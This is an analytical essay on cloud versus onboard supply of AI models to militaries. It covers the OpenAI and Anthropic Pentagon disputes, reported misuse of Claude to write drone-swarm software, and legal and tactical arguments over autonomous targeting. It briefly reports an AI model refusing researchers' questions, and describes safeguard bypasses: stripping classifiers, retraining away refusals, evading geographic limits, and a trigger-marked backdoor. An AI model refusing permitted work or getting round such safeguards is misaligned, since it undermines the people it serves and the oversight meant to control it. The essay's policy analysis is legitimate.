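
A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and answer with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden uses. If people find a way round the classifier, engineers can replace it, and the new version applies to every customer's next request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, look for suspicious activity, investigate it, ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

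All of this depends on the developer keeping the model's weights, or parameters, to itself. A customer who has the weights can run the model without the classifier, and the developer never sees the requests. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, often with a fairly small set of examples. The customer's copy will also still work if the developer cancels the licence.

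"Cloud" can also mean servers that the developer doesn't control. In the court case over Claude, the US government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The table compares the usual position in each arrangement.

| | Developer's own servers | Classified servers run for a government | Weights on a drone |
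|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter requests** | Yes | Only if the filter runs there too | No, the owner can remove the filter |
| **Update the model or filter** | At any time | When the servers' operator installs the update | When the owner installs it |
| **See how people use it** | Yes | Cleared staff at most | No |
| **Withdraw access** | Yes | Depends on the contract and who runs the servers | No |

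### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards and its security-cleared staff are involved. The company won't supply its models for edge devices, because customers might then use them in autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI is confident that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons under the deal, because such weapons "would require edge deployment".

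Under the contract, the department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This ban is narrower than the company's red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether. The department's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't require a person to approve each target, so the clause may not cover an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees another gap in the word "direct". According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, she thinks OpenAI could accept its models being part of an autonomous weapon as long as they don't make the final decision.

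OpenAI says the contract refers to today's rules, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. But in the wording OpenAI has published, only the sentence on testing gives the directive's date. The sentence on human control mentions department policy without a date, and the White House has ordered that policy to be updated. Other clauses may settle the point, but the full contract is not public, according to a comment from the University of Oxford.

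OpenAI and the department amended the agreement on 2 March to add language about surveillance of Americans, but they did not change the weapons clause. OpenAI can also terminate the contract if it learns that the department has broken it.

Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, thinks technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes her account that the Pentagon told OpenAI it could build and restrict its models however it liked, but should not govern military operations through usage policies. She has a point, because a classifier can block a request immediately, while a breach of contract may stay hidden for months.

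A classifier can check only the request and the answer. Suppose the department sends the model an aerial image and asks for the position of every missile launcher, and the model returns five positions. An officer might check them and pick two as targets, or a program might forward all five to waiting drones without anyone choosing among them. The request and the answer are the same in both cases, so the classifier can't tell whether a person or a machine selected the targets. OpenAI expects its cloud arrangement to let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, but to verify the one on autonomous weapons, it would also need to know what happens after the answer leaves the server. Its cleared staff might know this if the department tells them.

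### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he objected that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails they need don't exist. Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability,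 but the department did not accept.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had put scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, and only an automated laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception for the drones and told him to call whenever he needed another. Anthropic has called that description "patently false".

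Both scenarios involve defence against incoming weapons, where the case for automation is easiest to make, and Michael himself says Anthropic was willing to compromise on the first. His stronger, more general objection is that nobody can list in advance every exception a department of three million people will need, and that a supplier able to withdraw its software during an operation could put lives at risk. The military captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid with help from Palantir, which uses Claude, and Michael says Anthropic implied afterwards that it might withdraw its software in this way. Anthropic denies this too. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

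In March, Hegseth's department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation lets the department keep Claude out of its contracts. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged from the court's record that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

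Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, citing terms that forbid battlefield management and weapons development. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he added that the department does not use Claude for "war activities".

The appeals court's reasoning affects any company that wants to restrict a model it supplies. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This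 is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's account, in which the department lets suppliers' models refuse any request.

OpenAI's classifiers can also block a request in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon has accepted them, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The Pentagon's argument that it can't depend on a company gets stronger as that company gets better at enforcing its limits from a server.

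### Why Anthropic turned down a cloud-only deal

During Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, someone suggested settling the weapons question with a promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons. Claude might analyse intelligence before an operation but would not decide whether to kill. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, which relies on one unnamed source familiar with the negotiations, reports that Anthropic rejected the idea because the distinction between cloud and edge is now "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centres, and armed forces will want to keep them connected to the best models for as long as they can.

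The Pentagon is also trying to move cloud computing closer to the fighting through its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme. A server in a vehicle ten kilometres behind the front could be part of a cloud, and a ban on edge devices might not cover it.

OpenAI is right that cloud-only supply keeps its model from making decisions on a jammed drone, because a model in a data centre can't steer a drone whose link is down. But the US definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is, and a model needs very little contact with a drone to choose its target. An order with a position, a time and a type of object might take 50 bytes. Orders for 100 drones would then take 5,000 bytes, which even a weak link of 100,000 bits a second can carry in 0.4 seconds. If the enemy jams the link after that, each drone can use a small onboard detector and tracker to continue to the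 target the cloud model chose, and nobody can call it back.

Much of the work that leads to an attack happens before launch. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that large models in the cloud already do much of the identification, tracking and analysis for autonomous weapons. Steckler describes most American military AI as narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and finds that they have greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran. People still approve those targets, at least formally. A cloud-only rule doesn't control how many targets a model may propose or how much time a person has to review each one.

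Early in 2026, Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon competition with a plan for Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a fleet of drones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. Claude would not have chosen targets, and people could have monitored the system and shut it down. Anthropic didn't win. The proposal is consistent with the company's position because that position restricts who selects targets, but a similar system without that restriction could be an autonomous weapon run from a data centre.

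### Software written in the cloud

Developers can also use a hosted model to help build a weapon that never contacts it. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a small group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. Their design included a small onboard language model to decide when to attack, observe or return. According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involvement. The group had trained a separate vision model on captured footage from Ukraine to tell friendly from enemy equipment.

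Anthropic banned the accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Had the group used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, no developer could have noticed. The case is therefore decent evidence that hosting helps, though that help can come late. The group used rented servers to get round Anthropic's geographic restrictions, and used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The activity began in mid-May, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August, so the work may have gone on for up to three and a half months. The ban ended Claude's help but left the code on the group's computers.

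Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at optimising software for drones or missiles (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). As models improve at programming, keeping their weights off drones will do less to limit their use in weapons, because people can use a cloud model to write the software a drone runs.

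### GovAI's case for onboard supply

GovAI thinks refusing edge deployment could leave the US military with worse weapons. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so drone developers can't retrain the models on military data. The companies' safeguards also make it harder to use the models to write code for military autonomy, and the companies have not prioritised models that run efficiently outside data centres. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but GovAI finds that the best ones are Chinese. The military would then have to choose between Chinese models and possibly inferior American ones.

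Chinese open models trail the best American ones by roughly three to seven months, according to estimates collected in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. A military that used the Chinese models would therefore lose little capability. Security is the bigger worry. A developer could, for example, train a model to behave differently when it detects a particular marking, and ordinary tests would probably miss this unless they included the marking.

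GovAI recommends that American companies consider building smaller models for military purchase and giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions. It accepts that speeding up the development of autonomous drones carries risks, but wants companies to at least weigh them against the risks of refusing. It also asks companies to watch closely for adversaries using coding models to develop drones, as the Russian group did.

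Weight theft gives companies both a commercial and a security reason to refuse. Every drone of a given type would normally carry the same file, so an enemy needs to capture only one drone from a fleet of 1,000 and extract the weights. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, lists protecting weights as an open problem for AI agents that move between drones and servers, because current security models assume that an agent stays on trusted hardware. That assumption fails when a drone crashes behind enemy lines. If the drones carried a smaller model built for them, the company would not lose its best general-purpose model, but the enemy could still test disguises against the stolen one.

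GovAI's argument applies mostly to the future, because few drones can now carry a model as capable as today's best. Drone makers also need more than a model's weights. When Michelson and colleagues moved four open-weight decision models to a drone's computer, three failed, each for a different reason that could not have been predicted from the model's size. A company that supplied a model would also have to help make it work on the drone's computer.

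### Weapons that need no frontier model

Neither OpenAI's restriction nor GovAI's proposal determines whether autonomous weapons exist, because some don't depend on access to a hosted frontier model. The small detector that Scaleout names for its target-selecting drone has been freely available for years. Russia keeps developing the V2U, which CSIS considers probably fully autonomous, despite civilian casualties. *US, China race to build AI weapons* cites US officials as saying that Russia is also building Lancet drones that can circle and pick their own targets.

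This weakens cloud-only supply as a way to prevent autonomous weapons, though a company may still reasonably refuse to let its product make a decision it considers the product unfit for. It weakens GovAI's case less. GovAI expects militaries to field less robust autonomous systems anyway, so a more capable onboard model might replace a crude detector instead of a human pilot. Whether that would spare civilians depends on whether the larger model makes fewer mistakes under battlefield conditions, which nobody has yet shown.

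A company that doesn't want its models to select targets should prohibit this in the contract, wherever the models run, and ask for evidence that a person approved each target. The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for a treaty could supply some of this evidence without revealing the operation. The Pentagon would have to agree to keep these records, and it has already rejected a supplier over a restriction that didn't require any.

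## Does onboard AI justify fully autonomous targeting?

A ban on machine target selection costs an armed force something only if it needs weapons that choose their own targets. Supporters of such weapons usually argue from jamming:

1. In a serious war, jamming will break the links of many drones.
2. A drone that needs its link to reach the target will then fail.
3. A model on board can finish the task without the link.
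4. Rivals will use such drones, and a force without them will be at a disadvantage.

They conclude that armed forces need fully autonomous targeting.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though they are plausible and the ones about jamming match everyday experience in Ukraine. "Finish the task" can mean steering the last 500 metres to a truck that a pilot has marked, or finding a truck that nobody has looked at. Terminal guidance is enough to reach the marked truck, and it overcomes jamming as well as machine selection does. To justify machine selection, supporters also have to show that nobody could have chosen the target before the link failed.

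A rival's use of fully autonomous targeting is a weaker reason to adopt it than it seems. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia already lets AI choose the final target and may have done so in the Zaporizhzhia strike, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). That gives Ukraine a strong reason to build defences against such drones and to make its own drones work under jamming. It is a reason for Ukraine to let AI choose targets too only if doing so wins battles. Valle reports that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily.

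### What the Ukrainian figures measure

Hits using AI terminal guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform. RBC-Ukraine, the news agency that reported the figure, gives neither the number of hits nor the number of attempts, so the increase could reflect ten times as many drones with an unchanged hit rate.

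Brave1 and the defence ministry also ran Ukraine's first large trial of these guidance modules against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to its target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each of the seven companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

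If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. If all seven products were equally good, six passes would be most likely at a hit rate of about 76 percent. That is close to an earlier estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

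The agreement is encouraging, but the trial involved at most 21 flights, and the published account mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. Brave1 isn't neutral either, because it wants to spread the technology as widely as possible. Still, the gain from terminal guidance is probably large. None of these figures measures the further gain from letting a drone choose its target, because each drone in the trial pursued a target it had locked on to at the start of its attack.

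The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* includes another common figure, an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. The estimate covers all drones, and people fly most of them. If anything, it is evidence of how much a force can do while pilots still choose the targets.

### Cables, relays and an early lock

A pilot can keep control of a drone under jamming by replacing the radio link with a glass fibre. The drone unwinds the fibre behind it, and the fibre carries video and commands that a jammer can't reach. Both sides in Ukraine use such drones in large numbers.

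The main drawback of fibre-optic cable is its weight. Ordinary coated fibre weighs about 70 grams a kilometre, so 20 kilometres weighs 1.4 kilograms without the spool. The drones in Brave1's trial had to carry at least two kilograms, and on a drone that carried only that minimum, the cable would leave 600 grams or less for the warhead. The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap in a sharp turn, and every one-way flight uses up a new spool.

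A relay is a second aircraft that passes signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. A relay flying at 500 metres has a clear line of sight over flat ground to a drone flying at ten metres as far as 90 kilometres away. It also helps against jamming by sending commands from closer to the drone. If a jammer 500 metres from the drone transmits at the same power as the pilot or relay, its noise is 400 times as strong as commands from a pilot ten kilometres away, but 16 times as strong as commands from a relay two kilometres away. That may still be too much for the radio, and the enemy can shoot the relay down. A $5,000 relay adds $100 to the cost of each mission if it survives 50 missions, and $1,000 if it survives five.

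The pilot can also lock on to the target early and let the drone finish without a link. Nvidia sold its starter kit for the Orin Nano computer for $249 at the end of 2024, about half the price of a simple attack quadcopter, and a program that only follows a marked patch of the image can run on a much cheaper board. But the pilot must be able to recognise the target before jamming cuts the link. A six-metre truck that spans 20 pixels at 500 metres spans only five at two kilometres, so if jamming starts at that distance, the pilot would have to mark a shape too small to recognise. A lens with four times the magnification restores the 20 pixels but shows only a quarter of the width of the scene, so the pilot needs to know roughly where to look.

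| Method | Added cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | A new spool for each one-way flight, and less payload | Beyond the cable's length, or when it snaps |
| Relay aircraft | A second aircraft, shared among many flights | Close to a strong jammer, or when the enemy shoots it down |
| Early lock and terminal guidance | A small computer and a tracker | When the target is too small to recognise before the link fails, or disappears after the lock |

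Forces can combine these methods. For example, a relay might maintain the link until the drone is one kilometre from the target, and the tracker can then guide it the rest of the way. Together, the methods cover much of the fighting near the front, where most of the jamming is. They do not cover moving targets that are beyond the reach of any link and come into view only after the pilot has lost contact.

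### Speed, numbers and distance

Supporters of machine selection have better arguments than jamming.

The speed argument for autonomous targeting is most convincing in defence. Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second, five metres above the sea. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects it about 24 kilometres away, which leaves 80 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals take all 80 seconds. A perfect communications link would not help, because the delay comes from the officer's decisions. Navies have had guns that can fire automatically at such missiles since about 1980.

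An incoming missile is easy to identify because it flies fast and straight at the ship. A lorry on a road gives no comparable sign that it is a target. Some ground targets also appear only briefly, such as a missile launcher that fires and drives away within five minutes, but a pilot watching the launcher can select it within seconds. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument for letting machines select incoming weapons as targets than for letting a drone select vehicles.

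The number of people needed for large drone attacks is a stronger argument for automating flight than for automating targeting. Each small-drone strike takes three to six people, so sending 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000. But most of that work is flying, navigating and handling the aircraft. If software flew the drones and people only chose the targets, 50 people spending a minute on each target could make 1,000 choices in 20 minutes.

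Ukraine has shown this kind of saving on the ground. The UA.News article *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* describes a supply robot that drove itself for 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route in October 2026. A laser scan had mapped the route beforehand, and a person took over for one stretch of 1.4 kilometres. The unit wants one dispatcher to oversee several robots, and neither this nor the self-driving requires a robot to choose targets.

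Under pressure, the minute a person has to review each target can shrink to a few seconds, and the choice becomes a formality. Wood and colleagues point out that software which recommends targets can worsen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. They think autonomous weapons may be less prone to this problem because no person has to decide. Removing the person would remove the bias, but also any chance of catching the machine's mistakes, so the bias is a reason to give people more time or fewer targets.

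The case for letting a drone select its own target is strongest at long range. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 150 kilometres an hour arrives after 80 minutes. A truck seen at launch may by then be 67 kilometres away if it drives at 50 kilometres an hour. People can choose a refinery or a parked bomber from a satellite picture and send the drone to its coordinates, but they can't do that with a moving truck. If no communications link reaches that far, the drone can attack a vehicle only if it selects one itself.

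Destroying fuel trucks and air-defence launchers deep behind the front can decide a campaign, so a country under invasion has good reason to want that ability. But Irina Terekh of Fire Point, which builds weapons for such strikes, wants to keep a human involved in the decision, and another expert UNN interviewed doesn't expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term.

The case for fully autonomous targeting also gets weaker as the target looks more like a civilian vehicle. Few other vehicles resemble a launcher with four large missile tubes, but an army's fuel truck may be the same model as one that supplies petrol stations.

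### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) sets out the law's main requirements: warring parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These obligations fall on people, so the legal question is whether a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can still meet them.

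Distinction depends partly on recognizing military targets, which small detectors do badly when military vehicles are rare, because most of their alarms can then be false. It also protects people who have stopped fighting, so it is illegal to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone, whose operators understood his gestures and led him to their lines. A detector with a single class for "soldier" would have labeled him the same way before and after he surrendered.

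Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. A better camera can help estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan, which the image does not show. For example, destroying a truck full of shells may bring a large advantage the night before an offensive and a small one a week later.

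A commander can sometimes judge proportionality beforehand. Using a small warhead to destroy a tank in an empty field would rarely be disproportionate, whichever tank the drone finds. But if a family shelters beside the tank after the link fails, the commander's judgement no longer holds, and the drone's model may have no category that covers them.

Precautions include checking that the target is military and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it isn't. A drone with an onboard model can attack while out of contact, when people can't call it off. Limits set before launch can prevent some attacks on non-military targets, but they can't account for events nobody foresaw.

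The law requires only feasible precautions, so the cables and relays matter legally. If a unit has fibre-optic drones that can reach the target, its commander can't easily argue that human supervision was infeasible. That argument is much stronger for a truck 200 kilometres away, but the law may still require the commander not to attack if the drone can't tell that truck from a civilian one.

Responsibility is a separate problem. War crimes generally require some form of intent, knowledge or recklessness. If a commander reads a favourable test report and launches a drone in good faith, and the drone hits a bus, probably neither the commander nor the engineer who trained the model has committed a crime. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The gap is only partial, because the state remains responsible for its armed forces' violations, and a commander who launches a weapon known to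 be unreliable can be guilty. It also isn't unique to autonomous weapons, since human crews kill civilians by honest mistake without anyone going to prison.

But poor testing and missing records make the gap wider. To show recklessness, a prosecutor has to know what the commander knew about the model's errors. If testers never measured those errors, or the drone had just received a new model and destroyed its own log, there may be no evidence of what the commander knew. Anews reports that the UN human rights office raised the issue of accountability before November's conference in Geneva and doubted that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

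### Human error, Harpy and empty places

Human pilots make mistakes too. They get tired, work from grainy video and sometimes want revenge. If a pilot wrongly attacks two in every 100 civilian vehicles and a model only one, using the model would save lives, and it would be strange to insist on using the pilot.

GovAI found that neither small nor large models yet match a human drone operator, so the argument for replacing operators with better-performing models is hypothetical for now. On most drones, a pilot can choose the target and leave the steering to the model, so the relevant question is whether removing the pilot from that choice improves it, not whether the model outperforms the pilot overall. A model's mistakes also affect every drone that carries it, while a tired pilot may misjudge only one target.

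Human error is a good reason to have software check people's targeting decisions. NDTV reports that a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, and that the Pentagon announced an investigation. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check can prevent an attack but can't start one, so a false alarm delays a strike rather than killing anyone.

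People usually cite Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out and attacks radars, as evidence that autonomous weapons are not new. Wood and colleagues add older, simpler examples, such as the American Shrike missile, which homed in on radar signals.

Harpy's task is unusually easy, though. A military radar broadcasts a signal with a known frequency and pulse pattern, few civilian devices transmit anything similar, and the signal stops when the crew switches the radar off. Harpy can therefore identify its target without a camera. It can't tell whether the radar is next to a school, so the objection from proportionality remains. Its long service shows that an armed force can field a weapon that selects targets of one distinctive kind, but is weak evidence for a detector that has to tell one truck from another in the snow.

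The British Brimstone missile, another example that Wood and colleagues list, is closer to that case. Its radar can pick out armoured vehicles by itself after launch. In Afghanistan, British rules required a person to control the attack, and from 2008 the Royal Air Force had its existing autonomous missiles modified so that a crew could choose the target and mark it with a laser.

The case for fully autonomous targeting is much stronger where there are few civilians, such as on the open sea, on the seabed or in Ukraine's airspace. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022, so if an interceptor detects something the size and speed of a Russian Shahed attack drone, it is very unlikely to be an airliner. It might be a Ukrainian drone, though, and the wreckage still falls on somebody's land. Even so, RBC-Ukraine describes interceptors that pursue a Shahed by themselves only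 after an operator has locked on.

On present evidence, letting a machine select targets is defensible against incoming missiles and drones, and perhaps against a few kinds of equipment that don't resemble anything civilian, in places that people have checked. It is not defensible against trucks on ordinary roads, and even less so against people.

### Which objections better engineering could answer

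Several objections to fully autonomous targeting apply only to models on platforms without a communications link, but others would apply to any autonomous weapon, including one that a data centre controls over a perfect connection.

| Objection | Does it apply with a server and a good link? | Could engineers answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression or a new chip has changed the model's answers | Much less | Mostly, by testing the version that flies |
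| The drone carries an outdated model | Rarely | Partly, with expiry dates |
| Nobody can call off the attack | Only if nobody is watching | Partly, with short time limits |
| The explosion destroys the record | Less, because the server keeps its own | Partly |
| The model can't tell a civilian truck from a military one | Yes | Partly, for distinctive targets |
| Proportionality requires a judgement of military value | Yes | Only where a commander can judge beforehand |
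| Nobody may be criminally responsible | Yes | No, though good records help |
| A machine should not decide who dies | Yes | No |

Wood and colleagues argue that critics should specify which system they mean, because an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't hold for another. They think the concerns about limited "last mile" autonomy are mostly about reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. That seems right for a drone that follows a marked truck, but the moral objection to a drone that selects people would remain even if its model never made a mistake.

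Some objections aimed specifically at onboard models also apply to models in the cloud. A server that chooses targets for 1,000 drones has excellent logs and the newest model, but it can spread one error to every drone in a second.

### Washington moves towards more autonomy

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This argument for full autonomy rests on speed, with rivals' progress as a further reason.

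According to NDTV, the same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. It also holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine describes what the Pentagon expects but doesn't authorize any particular weapon. Authorization still falls under the directive on autonomous weapons.

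In June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended by late September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. Until one appears, the 2023 text and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" remain in force. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The natural reading is that the Pentagon doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but the department has not said so directly. It is reportedly developing some weapons that could fall into that category, including armed jet skis under the name Project Whiplash.

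Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The Pentagon plans to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to start work by 1 October, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

So far the command is only a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, while the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. But Vincent reports that the command itself needs approval from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing.

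Nothing in the published plans permits machines to select targets, but how the Pentagon chooses drones could affect how carefully it controls them. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote in October that the military will use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk. Units can count destroyed tanks fairly easily, but they will often not know about a mistaken attack by a drone that was out of contact. A drone that attacks too readily could therefore look like the best performer.

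### A softened text in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In December 2025, the text provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like the US definitions, this description applies wherever the computer is located. It would not cover a drone that only follows a truck its pilot has marked.

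Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a long-running dispute over "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A drone whose link is jammed can meet that standard if setting limits before launch is enough, but not if control means being able to intervene during an attack.

The experts agreed on a non-binding text on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told delegates that it characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and requires human judgement and control. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. He called it a "monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

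Others thought the text had been weakened considerably. Diplomats told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions that week to a draft most countries supported. Austria's delegate complained at the same UN meeting of deleted paragraphs and of last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, from a few delegations. Outsiders could not immediately judge how much the changes had weakened the text, because it was not public when countries agreed to it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

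The United States prefers guidelines or something similar because it holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Le Poidevin lists Russia, India and Turkey among the countries that support this position. Russia's delegate told the UN meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Existing law does apply, but a treaty could settle two questions it leaves open: how long before a strike a target may be selected, and whether a drone must abort when its link fails.

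Support for negotiations had grown in the meantime. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations immediately. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations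 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. Few countries have more experience of jamming or a stronger reason to want weapons that resist it. Ukraine's position therefore weakens the argument that jamming rules out legal limits, though it doesn't prove that a protocol would leave the country's defence unharmed.

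Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, takes nearly the same position and would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. In Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC contrasts the unpredictability of autonomous weapons with the distinct path of a bullet.

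Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended that any autonomous weapons it would not ban attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and within a limited area, where no civilians are present. It also says people should supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. A drone that hunts radars in empty desert could meet most of these conditions, but it would break the supervision condition as soon as it lost contact with its operators. Terminal guidance towards a truck that a pilot has chosen would remain legal under a treaty with these rules, because the ICRC also counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects its own targets.
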